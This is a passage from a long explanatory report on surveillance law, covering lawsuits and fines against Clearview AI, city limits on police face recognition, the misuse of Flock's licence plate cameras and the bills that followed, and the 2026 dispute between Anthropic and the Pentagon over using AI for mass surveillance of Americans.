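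Contract law helped LinkedIn more than hacking law did. In November 2022, a judge found that hiQ had broken the LinkedIn user agreement it had accepted, by scraping and by having contractors use fake accounts. The following month, hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent order to stop. But a site's terms may not bind a scraper that never logs in. Meta lost to the data company Bright Data on that point in January 2024. X lost to Bright Data in May 2024, partly because the judge thought X's contract claims conflicted with copyright law.

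Facebook, Google, Twitter and other platforms sent Clearview letters in early 2020 telling it to stop scraping their sites, but none of them appears to have sued. Their users couldn't force them to sue, because a contract between a platform and a scraper protects the platform. The platform may have its own reasons not to test the law on scraping.

Some of the people in the photographs sued under laws against the commercial use of a person's identity. California's version provides $750 in fixed damages. A Virginia group also sued under that state's computer crime law. Hamilton agreed with the trial judge that these claims were "novel and untested" and fitted the facts less well than claims under Illinois's biometric law, because none of the other statutes specifically targeted biometric data.

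### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, after a company that ran fingerprint payments in shops went bankrupt and left customers wondering who would buy their fingerprints. The Act requires a private company to inform people in writing and get their written consent before it collects a fingerprint or a scan of face geometry. It also forbids companies to sell or profit from such data, even with consent. The Act does not cover ordinary photographs, but several courts have held that it covers face scans made from them. It therefore applies when Clearview turns a picture into a vector.

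BIPA's private right of action provides $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees and possibly a court order. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person need not prove any harm beyond the violation. For a million people, even the lower sum comes to $1 billion, which gives lawyers a financial reason to take these cases.

They can also produce absurd totals. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees used a fingerprint scanner at work, estimated that it might owe $17 billion. Legislators amended the Act in August 2024 to limit each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data. In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied that limit to pending cases, according to Reed Smith's *Seventh Circuit confirms retroactive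 application of BIPA's 2024 amendment*.

Hamilton lists BIPA settlements of $650 million by Facebook, $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap. In November 2021, several months after a judge approved its settlement, Facebook announced that it would switch off its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Facebook cited wider public concern, so the lawsuit was probably one reason among several.

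The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in Illinois in May 2020 for collecting people's face geometry without their consent. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protects its analysis of public photographs as speech. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021 (ACLU, *Exhibit 2 Signed Settlement Agreement*), and the two sides settled in May 2022.

Clearview agreed to a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most businesses and other private parties access to its database, according to ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*. The journalist Smalley reported that it also agreed to stop serving Illinois government agencies for five years. Clearview also agreed to stop giving individual police officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. The settlement lets Illinois residents keep their faces out of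 search results, but they have to send Clearview a photograph to do so.

The ban changed Clearview's customer base. Its early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage, and the department store Macy's became a defendant in the class action. Plaintiffs also alleged that Clearview had given access to political allies, including members of Congress. Hamilton found that since the settlement, if not earlier, Clearview's only customers have been government agencies and their contractors.

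**The class action.** People across the United States brought a separate set of cases, which a court combined in Chicago. The plaintiffs sought money, but Clearview had little. They valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024. At $1,000 each, awards to 225,000 claimants, fewer than one in fifty Illinois residents, would have equaled that entire sum. The mediator, a retired judge, said that Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions.

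The lawyers therefore negotiated a share of the company for the class. If Clearview went public or was sold, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake, about $51.75 million at that valuation. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or, by September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Each Illinois resident in the class would get ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. If 100 million people had claimed equal shares, each would have received about 50 cents before legal fees.

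The settlement put no new limits on what Clearview could do. None of the eight original class representatives accepted it, and the lawyers replaced them with four people who did. Smalley reported that 22 state attorneys general and the District of Columbia objected that it did too little to prevent future harm. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the settlement effectively required class members to endorse the activity they were suing over, because they would earn more if Clearview prospered.

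A trial judge approved the deal in March 2025, but the appeals court threw it out on July 13, 2026, on the procedural ground that nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. Hamilton saw no inherent problem with payment in equity or with the lack of an order against Clearview's conduct. The company was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement, and a trial might have used up its assets before it could pay anyone. The case is now back with the trial court.

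Clearview is an example of the limit on liability in Shavell's model, in which a company can't pay more than it has. Damages under BIPA are many times what Clearview could pay, but claimants who want to be paid need the company to survive.

### The GDPR and the uncollected fines

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations that handle personal data, and gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. An organisation generally needs the person's explicit consent or one of a short list of other grounds to use such data, even if it comes from a public photograph. The GDPR also applies to a company outside Europe if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe. Regulators can order deletion and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

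Several regulators found that Clearview had broken these rules:

| Country | Year | Fine | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid in 2025 |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No payment reported |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million | Before the courts |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | No payment reported |

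EU countries have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, close to half of its 2024 valuation, and none of the regulators appears to have collected anything. In April 2025, a member of Italy's data protection authority was still working with American officials to notify Clearview of its 2022 fine, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. Italians' data remained on the company's servers despite the order to delete it.

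European regulators knew what Clearview had done but couldn't make it pay their fines. The company has no offices or known assets in the EU that they could seize, and American courts generally refuse to enforce fines imposed by foreign governments. This differs from the case of shops that secretly scan their customers, where the difficulty was detecting the scanning.

European regulators have had more success against Clearview's customers. In February 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The police were within the authority's jurisdiction and could pay the fine. The Dutch regulator has warned Dutch organisations that they may face heavy fines for using Clearview, and said it would investigate whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In Austria, the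 privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025. A conviction could affect executives who want to travel to Europe, even if the company has no money there.

In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned both decisions in October 2023. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring people in the UK, but held that the law did not cover services to foreign governments' police and security agencies, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment on territorial and material* explains.

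A higher tribunal reversed that ruling on October 6, 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held that a private company is not exempt from the GDPR just because its clients carry out state functions. They also read "monitoring" broadly. It can include software collecting and sorting data that someone may later use to profile a person, even if no human watches anyone. The GDPR also covers a company if its processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

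Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it on October 19–21, 2026. The company argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, replied that Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). The group argues that the company must lose if the judges find that it monitors people itself.

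No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the first tribunal, which has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. The regulator would then still have to collect the money in the United States.

### Orders to delete data and models

A fine lets a company keep what it gained from unlawfully obtained data. An order to delete the data and any model trained on it takes away some of that gain, so it also restricts development.

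The best-known example is the order against Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Everalbum had told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on. In fact, the feature was on by default for most of them. From May 2018, Everalbum let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU, which all had laws on biometric data, choose whether to use face recognition. It also combined millions of faces from users' albums with public collections to train a face recognition system that it offered to businesses. It kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts.

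An FTC order that became final in May 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photographs of users who had closed their accounts, face vectors made without users' express consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. The FTC imposed no fine, but losing the models could cost a company more than a fine, because it would have to pay for new data and training. Everalbum's successor, Paravision, said it had already released a model that used no Ever photographs.

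The FTC went further against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said its employees had wrongly accused customers as a result. The settlement restricted both use and development by banning the chain from using face recognition for security for five years and requiring it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

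In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said that these regulators can similarly order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model if milder measures would not be enough.

The effect of a deletion order against Clearview would depend on what it covered. If the company had to delete only its vectors, it could compute them again from the photographs. If it had to delete only the matching model, it could train another on lawfully obtained faces or license one from a competitor. The database of photographs and links, which took years to collect, would be the hardest part to replace, but Clearview could start scraping again unless the order also forbade that.

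A photograph rarely shows where the person lives, so Clearview might have to identify which faces are British before it could comply with a British deletion order. That may be one reason why the company regards such an order as a threat to its whole business.

The FTC's case against Everalbum would also be hard to repeat against Clearview, which never promised anything to most people in its database. The FTC would probably have to show that the scraping was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial injury, that people could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. Clearview would then cite the crimes its customers have solved as a benefit.

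### Why Clearview still operates

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) was the most effective of these laws. It stopped Clearview from selling to most private customers across the United States, and to Illinois agencies for five years. Its reach extended beyond Illinois because Clearview could not easily separate Illinois faces from the rest, so almost any sale anywhere risked a claim from someone in the state. BIPA also let campaigners sue without relying on a regulator, and the potential damages were large enough to make Clearview negotiate. The GDPR discouraged European police from using the service, while hacking and theft laws had almost no effect.

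None of these laws stopped Clearview from collecting faces. In 2022 the ACLU reported that the company claimed to have more than 10 billion faceprints, and by early 2026 Clearview was advertising six times as many images. The laws also did not stop sales to the US federal government or to police outside Illinois. BIPA covers private entities, and it exempts contractors while they work for state or local agencies in Illinois. According to Hamilton, the objectors to the class settlement could not name any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate.

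Clearview's government business grew while the lawsuits continued. In September 2025, the immigration agency ICE signed a no-bid contract with the company, worth $3.75 million at first and up to $9.225 million if the agency used all its options, which run to September 2027. The stated purposes in the USAspending (2025) record are to identify victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases and to investigate assaults on officers, which could include a scuffle at a demonstration.

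Customs and Border Protection bought Clearview access for two Border Patrol sectors for $45,000 in June 2025, and 15 licences for its intelligence staff for $225,000 in February 2026. Biometric Update found no public privacy assessment for the larger purchase. The FBI, the Army and the Marshals Service also appear in contract records, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. Clearview also has local customers, including Nashville's airport police, who have used it since May 2020, as Pipitone found in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*.

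Some of this work is hard to object to. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations. In Florida, a man charged with killing a friend in a car crash went free after his lawyer used Clearview to find a witness who had pulled him from the passenger seat. But a mistaken match can do serious harm. In 2022, Georgia police arrested Randal Reid over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after Louisiana investigators relied on a Clearview match. He spent almost a week in jail. A law that closed Clearview would prevent arrests like Reid's, but it would also stop defense lawyers from using Clearview to find witnesses. A law on use could require independent evidence before an arrest and still let lawyers and investigators search.

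A ban on face recognition research would have done little to stop Clearview, because many companies sell good matching software. The scarce part of its system is the database. Lawmakers could have restricted the database by requiring consent before anyone makes a faceprint, applying that rule to government contractors, and backing it with an effective penalty in the country where the company has its assets. BIPA does much of this when a company sells to private customers. The EU's AI Act now bans untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases, but regulators may find the ban as hard to enforce against Clearview as their earlier orders.

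Clearview's case supports only the broader version of Perault's proposal, which allows new laws where existing ones leave a gap. The laws against hacking and theft that Andreessen relied on did not stop Clearview. The company changed its business only because of a law written specifically for biometric data, which covers collection as well as use.

PimEyes, a rival that Vlačihová discusses in *60 miliard tváří*, offers face searches to the general public. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview is testing a tool that takes a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

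Clearview's legal position could still change. New York's senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026. A California court has set a jury trial for March 2027 in a case that also names four law enforcement agencies, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. The case would be the first against Clearview to reach a jury. The five-year limit on sales to Illinois agencies also ends in 2027, and Clearview could then offer its service to Chicago's police again.

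## Limits on police cameras and face recognition in American cities

Most of the laws that opponents tried to use against Clearview did not restrict its police customers. Some American cities have instead forbidden their police to use face recognition, and some states let police run camera networks but limit what they may search for. These laws restrict how the government uses surveillance, and they work only if police obey them.

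### San Francisco's ban and the places that followed

In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The ordinance also required departments to get the board's approval before acquiring other surveillance equipment. It did not apply to private businesses or federal agencies, and software companies in the city could still develop face recognition. Seven months later, the board had to amend the ordinance because it had accidentally outlawed city employees' iPhones, which unlock by scanning a face.

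Reuters counted about two dozen state and local governments that restricted face recognition from 2019 through 2021, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. Portland, Oregon, went further and banned shops and other private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

Some governments that had restricted police surveillance soon loosened their rules as crime rose. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's permission, but a year later it allowed the technology for a list of purposes, provided the software scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests. New Orleans replaced its ban with a narrower rule in July 2022. San Francisco kept its ban on face recognition, but in March 2024 its voters let police try out other new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval.

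### Searches by neighbouring police forces

San Francisco's ordinance forbids city departments to run face recognition or to use information from anyone else's. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that the city's police had nonetheless asked other forces to run at least five searches since the ban, none of which found a match. It also reported that police in Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force, and that one officer had replied "That's him!" to a set of photographs.

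The San Francisco searches appeared in a summary that the police had given the board. Public records requests and confidential sources revealed the Austin searches. A San Francisco police spokesman acknowledged that the search requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalize the department.

These numbers are small compared with those in New York, where police had no such ban and used face recognition in about 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, according to Amnesty International. New York has about ten times as many people as San Francisco, so a similar rate in San Francisco would have meant about 2,000 cases. The true number in San Francisco may well be higher than five, because a favour between officers can leave no record beyond an email. Even so, the ban probably prevented most of the searches that police would otherwise have made.

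### Live face recognition in New Orleans

Under New Orleans's 2022 rules, officers could use face recognition to find a suspect in a violent crime, but not to watch the public. They had to send the suspect's picture to a state centre, where two examiners had to agree on any match. Politico found that the 19 requests police made in roughly the first ten months led to one arrest.

Officers also had a faster method through Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer. The group operates thousands of cameras on private property in the city, and more than 200 of them could recognise faces. When one of these cameras matched someone on the group's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

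The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025. Project NOLA's founder told the newspaper that the cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The figure was hard to check because the city kept no count. At least four people were arrested for non-violent offences. The police had left these cases out of the reports they were required to give the city council, so the council's main means of oversight failed.

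The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they were lawful. No penalty for the department or its officers became public, and within weeks the council was considering an ordinance to legalise live face recognition.

The rules did not apply to Project NOLA, which kept its cameras running. When ten men escaped from the city's jail that May, the cameras helped the state police find one of them. To prevent a private network from doing what the police are not allowed to do, a city would have to regulate the network too, as Portland does, or penalize officers for accepting its help.

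### What Flock's cameras record

Licence plate readers photograph each passing vehicle, turn the plate into text, and store it with the place and time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) explains. They can alert an officer at once if the plate is on a "hot list" of wanted vehicles. They can also keep the record so that police can later trace where a car has been. About 22% of American police departments use these readers, including every department that serves more than a million people.

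The largest supplier is Flock Safety. Besides the licence plate, its cameras capture a vehicle's colour, make and model, and features such as bumper stickers and temporary tags (West Virginia Legislature, 2026). An officer who doesn't know the plate can therefore search for a black pickup with a particular sticker, and the sticker may reveal the driver's politics.

Flock has more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion vehicles a month, according to *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The United States has roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so the cameras record each one about 70 times a month on average. The network may be larger. Security researcher Joshua Michael published a map in September 2026 showing more than 170,000 Flock cameras in use, according to *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two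 high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026).

Many police departments keep license plate reader records for 30 days. New Hampshire requires police to delete them within three minutes unless the plate matches a hot list. A three-minute limit still lets police stop a stolen car as it passes a camera, but they can't look up where an innocent driver went last week.

A department that shares its cameras through Flock's national network can search those of other participating departments. An officer enters a license plate or a description and gives a reason for the search, which then appears in the audit log of every department whose cameras it covered. Someone reading one small town's log can therefore see what police across the country have searched for.

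### Immigration, abortion and protest searches

Illinois has banned sharing license plate data for immigration enforcement or abortion investigations since January 2024. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media obtained a log of searches of Flock license plate cameras from the police in Danville, Illinois. It listed more than 4,000 searches that officers around the country had made for federal authorities or for apparent immigration purposes. ICE could ask a local officer to search, so it did not need its own contract with Flock.

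That same month, a Texas sheriff's deputy searched more than 83,000 cameras, including some in Illinois, for a woman and entered her abortion in the log as the reason. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

Since 2016, California has banned its police from sharing licence plate data with agencies outside the state. Out-of-state agencies nevertheless ran 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's plate data, according to logs obtained by The San Francisco Standard in 2025. At least 19 of the searches were marked as related to ICE. A software setting led to far more illegal sharing than officers doing favours for outside agencies, because a department that leaves its camera data open to the whole country breaks the law with every out-of-state search.

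Police also used the cameras to monitor protests, which many states' laws did not forbid. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, collected logs of about 12 million searches and found hundreds related to protests. *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage* (Cox, 2026) reports that Flock itself taught officers how to surveil people at the anti-Trump "No Kings" protests.

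After the revelations of May 2025, Flock stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, and introduced a tool to block forbidden searches in real time. Blocking outside access is the stronger measure, because a filter that relies on the stated reason can't stop an officer who types "theft investigation" instead of "ICE". The known totals of forbidden searches are minimums for the same reason, since the logs reveal only those for which officers gave the real reason.

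Some officers have used the cameras for private purposes. Smalley reported that five Indianapolis police officers were arrested on September 23, 2026, for allegedly tracking people they knew, in some cases with hundreds of searches. Criminal charges are much more serious than anything that followed the breaches in San Francisco or New Orleans. They are also easier to bring against an officer who spied on a former partner than against one who did a favour for another agency.

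### The police case for the cameras

The strongest argument for plate readers is that many crimes involve a car, and witnesses often remember cars poorly. Police and a Flock executive told Kentucky lawmakers in September 2026 that the cameras help officers find suspects quickly (Horsley, 2026, *Warrants for Flock searches?*). Senator Katie Britt of Alabama, who has also criticised misuse of the data, said surveillance cameras had helped save people in danger in her state.

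Flock has claimed that its technology helps solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. The figure comes from a 2024 study by the company's employees, and police may have consulted cameras in cases they would have solved anyway.

Independent evidence is thinner and more mixed:

- In a randomised trial published in 2011, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent patrols with plate readers to crime hot spots in two neighbouring parts of Virginia. They found no measurable effect on crime.
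- A trial in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018, found that patrol cars with working readers detected far more stolen cars than those without. More than a third of the alerts were misreadings.
- Christopher Koper and Lum studied a large network of readers in 2019, and their results suggested that it helped police solve car thefts and robberies.

The case for the cameras is therefore good for stolen cars, plausible for robbery and unproven for crime as a whole. But the two trials tested license plate readers on patrol cars, and nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of Flock's national network, which can search for a car by description.

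License plate readers collect much more data than police need to find stolen cars. When California's state auditor examined the Los Angeles police in 2020, the department held 320 million plate images, and only 0.1% had matched a hot list when the camera took them. Detectives sometimes need the rest, because they may not know which car matters until days after a murder. The dispute is mainly about who may search those records, and for how long.

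### The Senate hearing and the bills of autumn 2026

The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2026 that no federal law deals specifically with police use of plate readers. That month, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on the cameras. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, and the heads of three other surveillance companies declined to testify, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026).

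Lindsey Isaacs of Florida told U.S. senators that she spent 13 days in jail over a crash that killed three people. A Flock camera had photographed her black Dodge Durango about three miles from the scene. The car in the crash was also a Durango, but a witness had described it as maroon (Figueroa, 2026, *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*). The camera seems to have recorded her car correctly, and investigators drew the wrong conclusion. A warrant requirement might not have helped her, since a judge could well have approved a search for Durangos near a fatal crash. A rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest would have been more useful.

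Witnesses disagreed about how far Congress should go. Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, proposed that police should usually need a warrant to see where a car has been. He said police could still find missing children and stolen cars, and the cameras could stay on. Chad Marlow of the ACLU warned that someone would eventually be tempted to use so much data against gun owners or people seeking abortions. He has since called a ban the only way to keep people fully safe.

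Others at the ACLU are more open to regulation. Epstein (2026) writes for its Massachusetts branch, in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, that some of these tools have valid police uses with proper guardrails. The national ACLU has also published a model bill to regulate license plate readers.

Much like Marlow, Hawley sees the data as a temptation, but Hawley's bill would keep the cameras. The table compares the bill with the main alternatives.

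| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Act | Sanders, Merkley, Ocasio-Cortez | Stop federal agencies using plate readers or their data, and withhold federal funds from states and cities that allow them | Federal use, and local use through funding |
| Stop Flock Abuse Act | Hawley | Require written approval for each search and deletion after ten days, and keep face recognition out of the networks | Searches, storage and one product feature |
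| Flock-Off Act | Massie | Forbid spending federal money on the cameras or their data | Purchases |
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act | Burchett | Forbid federal agencies to buy or use systems that track people | Federal purchases and use |
| PRIVACY Act | Self | Require a warrant before federal agencies search state or local camera data | A kind of search |

None of these measures bans the product itself. Despite its name, the Ban Flock Act would still let companies make and sell plate-reading cameras, and would not directly forbid cities or private owners to use them (Ludwig, 2026, *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*). Instead, states and cities would have to prohibit plate readers to keep receiving certain funds from five federal departments, including those for transport, housing and health. Toll cameras would be exempt, and Congress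 could later permit specific police uses if the data were deleted within 48 hours.

Few cities could afford to refuse, but courts may strike down a condition this broad. In 2012, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money to make them expand the programme. States could argue that threatening their health and housing funds over traffic cameras is similarly coercive.

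The U.S. House of Representatives' *Flock-Off Act* (2026) would restrict cities less, because they could keep cameras they paid for with local taxes. It would bar federal agencies and recipients of federal grants from spending federal money on the cameras or on access to their data. Agencies would have 180 days to remove existing systems. A city that broke the rule would lose further money under the same programme until it repaid what it had misspent.

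The bill makes exceptions for toll collection and for border security cameras within a mile of the northern or southern border. The ban also covers cameras that extract faces, voices or gaits, so it may apply to some airport face checks as well as to police cameras. But it applies only if the camera sends its images or data to a "remote or cloud-based system", so a vendor might avoid it by designing a reader that stores and searches everything inside the camera.

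Of the five bills, Hawley's comes closest to restricting a product, because it would keep face recognition out of plate reader networks. But its main provisions regulate searches, and they would affect local police who take no federal money for cameras. At the average of 70 records per vehicle a month, a ten-day limit would leave about 23 records of each car on file, and the 48-hour limit in the Ban Flock Act would leave fewer than five.

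In early October, Smalley reported that it was unclear whether congressional leaders would find time for votes on any of these bills before the new Congress in January.

### What makes a breach visible or costly

Most of the known misuse of Flock was exposed because outsiders could obtain the logs of police searches. Hawley's bill would shield drivers' data from public records requests, which would prevent a stalker from requesting a record of someone's movements. But if the shield also covered search logs, reporters could no longer use them to find searches like those in Danville. SlashGear's *This US State Wants To Put A Leash On License Plate Camera* describes a compromise in SB 6002, a Washington State bill. Agencies would keep records of access for five years and could release them only as anonymised research data. A log that hides the plate but shows the officer's department, the date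 and the reason would be enough to reveal most forbidden searches.

Hawley would also require supervisors to audit searches. If a supervisor checks a random 5% of searches, an officer who makes 100 improper searches has a 99% chance of having at least one reviewed, but an officer who makes one has a 5% chance. The supervisor must also recognise the search as improper, which is hard when the officer has given a false reason. And supervisors may not want to find improper searches. New Orleans's police left embarrassing arrests out of their reports, and the California auditor found in 2020 that the four agencies it examined had failed to audit their searches properly.

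Outside auditors have done better. In August 2025, Illinois's secretary of state announced that an audit had found Customs and Border Protection using Illinois licence plate data. Flock then paused its trial programmes with federal agencies.

**Exclusion of evidence.** Burchett's bill appears to be H.R. 9800, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, would require federal agencies to delete data obtained in violation of it and bar the data from court. Under such a rule, an agency seeking a conviction would gain nothing from an unlawful search. Judges are reluctant to exclude plate reader evidence without a statute. A judge in Norfolk, Virginia, excluded it in 2024 because police had no warrant, but an appeals court reversed the decision the following year. Exclusion does not help people whom the police never prosecute, such as a protester or an officer's former girlfriend.

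California's plate reader law lets people sue for at least $2,500, but only if a violation has harmed them. Most drivers never learn that anyone searched for their car. Illinois's biometric law doesn't require harm, but it doesn't apply to the police. The Ban Flock Act would let people sue the federal government over violations of their rights.

Lawsuits can change police practice when a victim learns that face recognition led to the arrest. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. To settle his lawsuit in 2024, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face search alone. It also agreed to audit past cases in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

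**Control of funds.** A city council can end a contract without proving that anyone broke the law. Fortune (2026) reported that at least ten local governments in Arizona dropped or restricted Flock within about a year. One was Pinal County, whose sheriff, Ross Teeple, told the Senate hearing that Flock had dismissed his questions about whether people were recognisable in its pictures. The threat of lost sales probably did more to change Flock's product than any court. But this threat affects only the supplier in the news, and some police departments have recently cancelled their Flock contracts and signed with another licence plate reader company.

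## Government purchase of personal data and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Licence plate cameras are one source of records about where people go. American government agencies also buy such records from companies, usually without a judge's approval. In 2026 these purchases became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that did not want the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

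### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The US military was using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, on classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

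In a public statement explaining the refusal, Amodei supported the use of AI for foreign intelligence but pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model can combine them into a picture of someone's whole life, and do the same for millions of people. The price is probably no obstacle. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to unmask a forum user, and at that rate a million attempts would cost at most $4 million.

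Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and noted that such surveillance is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits on its use of AI. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the department, not to a tech company.

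On February 27 Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. The formal notice followed on March 4, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's post, accepting use for all lawful purposes. Within days, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added a clause that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the Pentagon buys. As written, the clause comes close to the limit Anthropic had wanted, so the Pentagon may have objected less to the limit than to Anthropic's insistence on it. But the clause covers only intentional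 surveillance, and outsiders can't see how the Pentagon applies it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on March 26. In August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

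The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of the danger.

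In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20. Neither court decided whether the military may use AI to analyse data on Americans that it has bought.

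### Why "lawful" settled little

Parnell's statement that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal is only partly true. American law regulates particular ways of collecting information, such as tapping a phone or demanding records from an email company, but it has no general offence of mass surveillance. An analyst who asks a model to study records the Pentagon has bought is not intercepting anything. The Pentagon could therefore keep a promise to obey the law and still compile profiles of millions of people, which is why Anthropic wanted a contract stricter than the law.

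What counts as "lawful" can also change during a contract, because Congress can pass a new statute or government lawyers can adopt a new interpretation, sometimes in secret. A supplier that accepts all lawful uses therefore accepts any that become lawful later. The law can also become more restrictive, as it did in June 2026, when the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to more phone location records.

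### Phone location and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only if the police describe what they will search and show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence there.

Records held by companies long had little protection from the government. Under the third-party doctrine, people who give information to a company can no longer expect it to stay private from the government. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in United States v. Miller (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in Smith v. Maryland (1979). A list of dialled numbers reveals much less about a person than smartphone data does.

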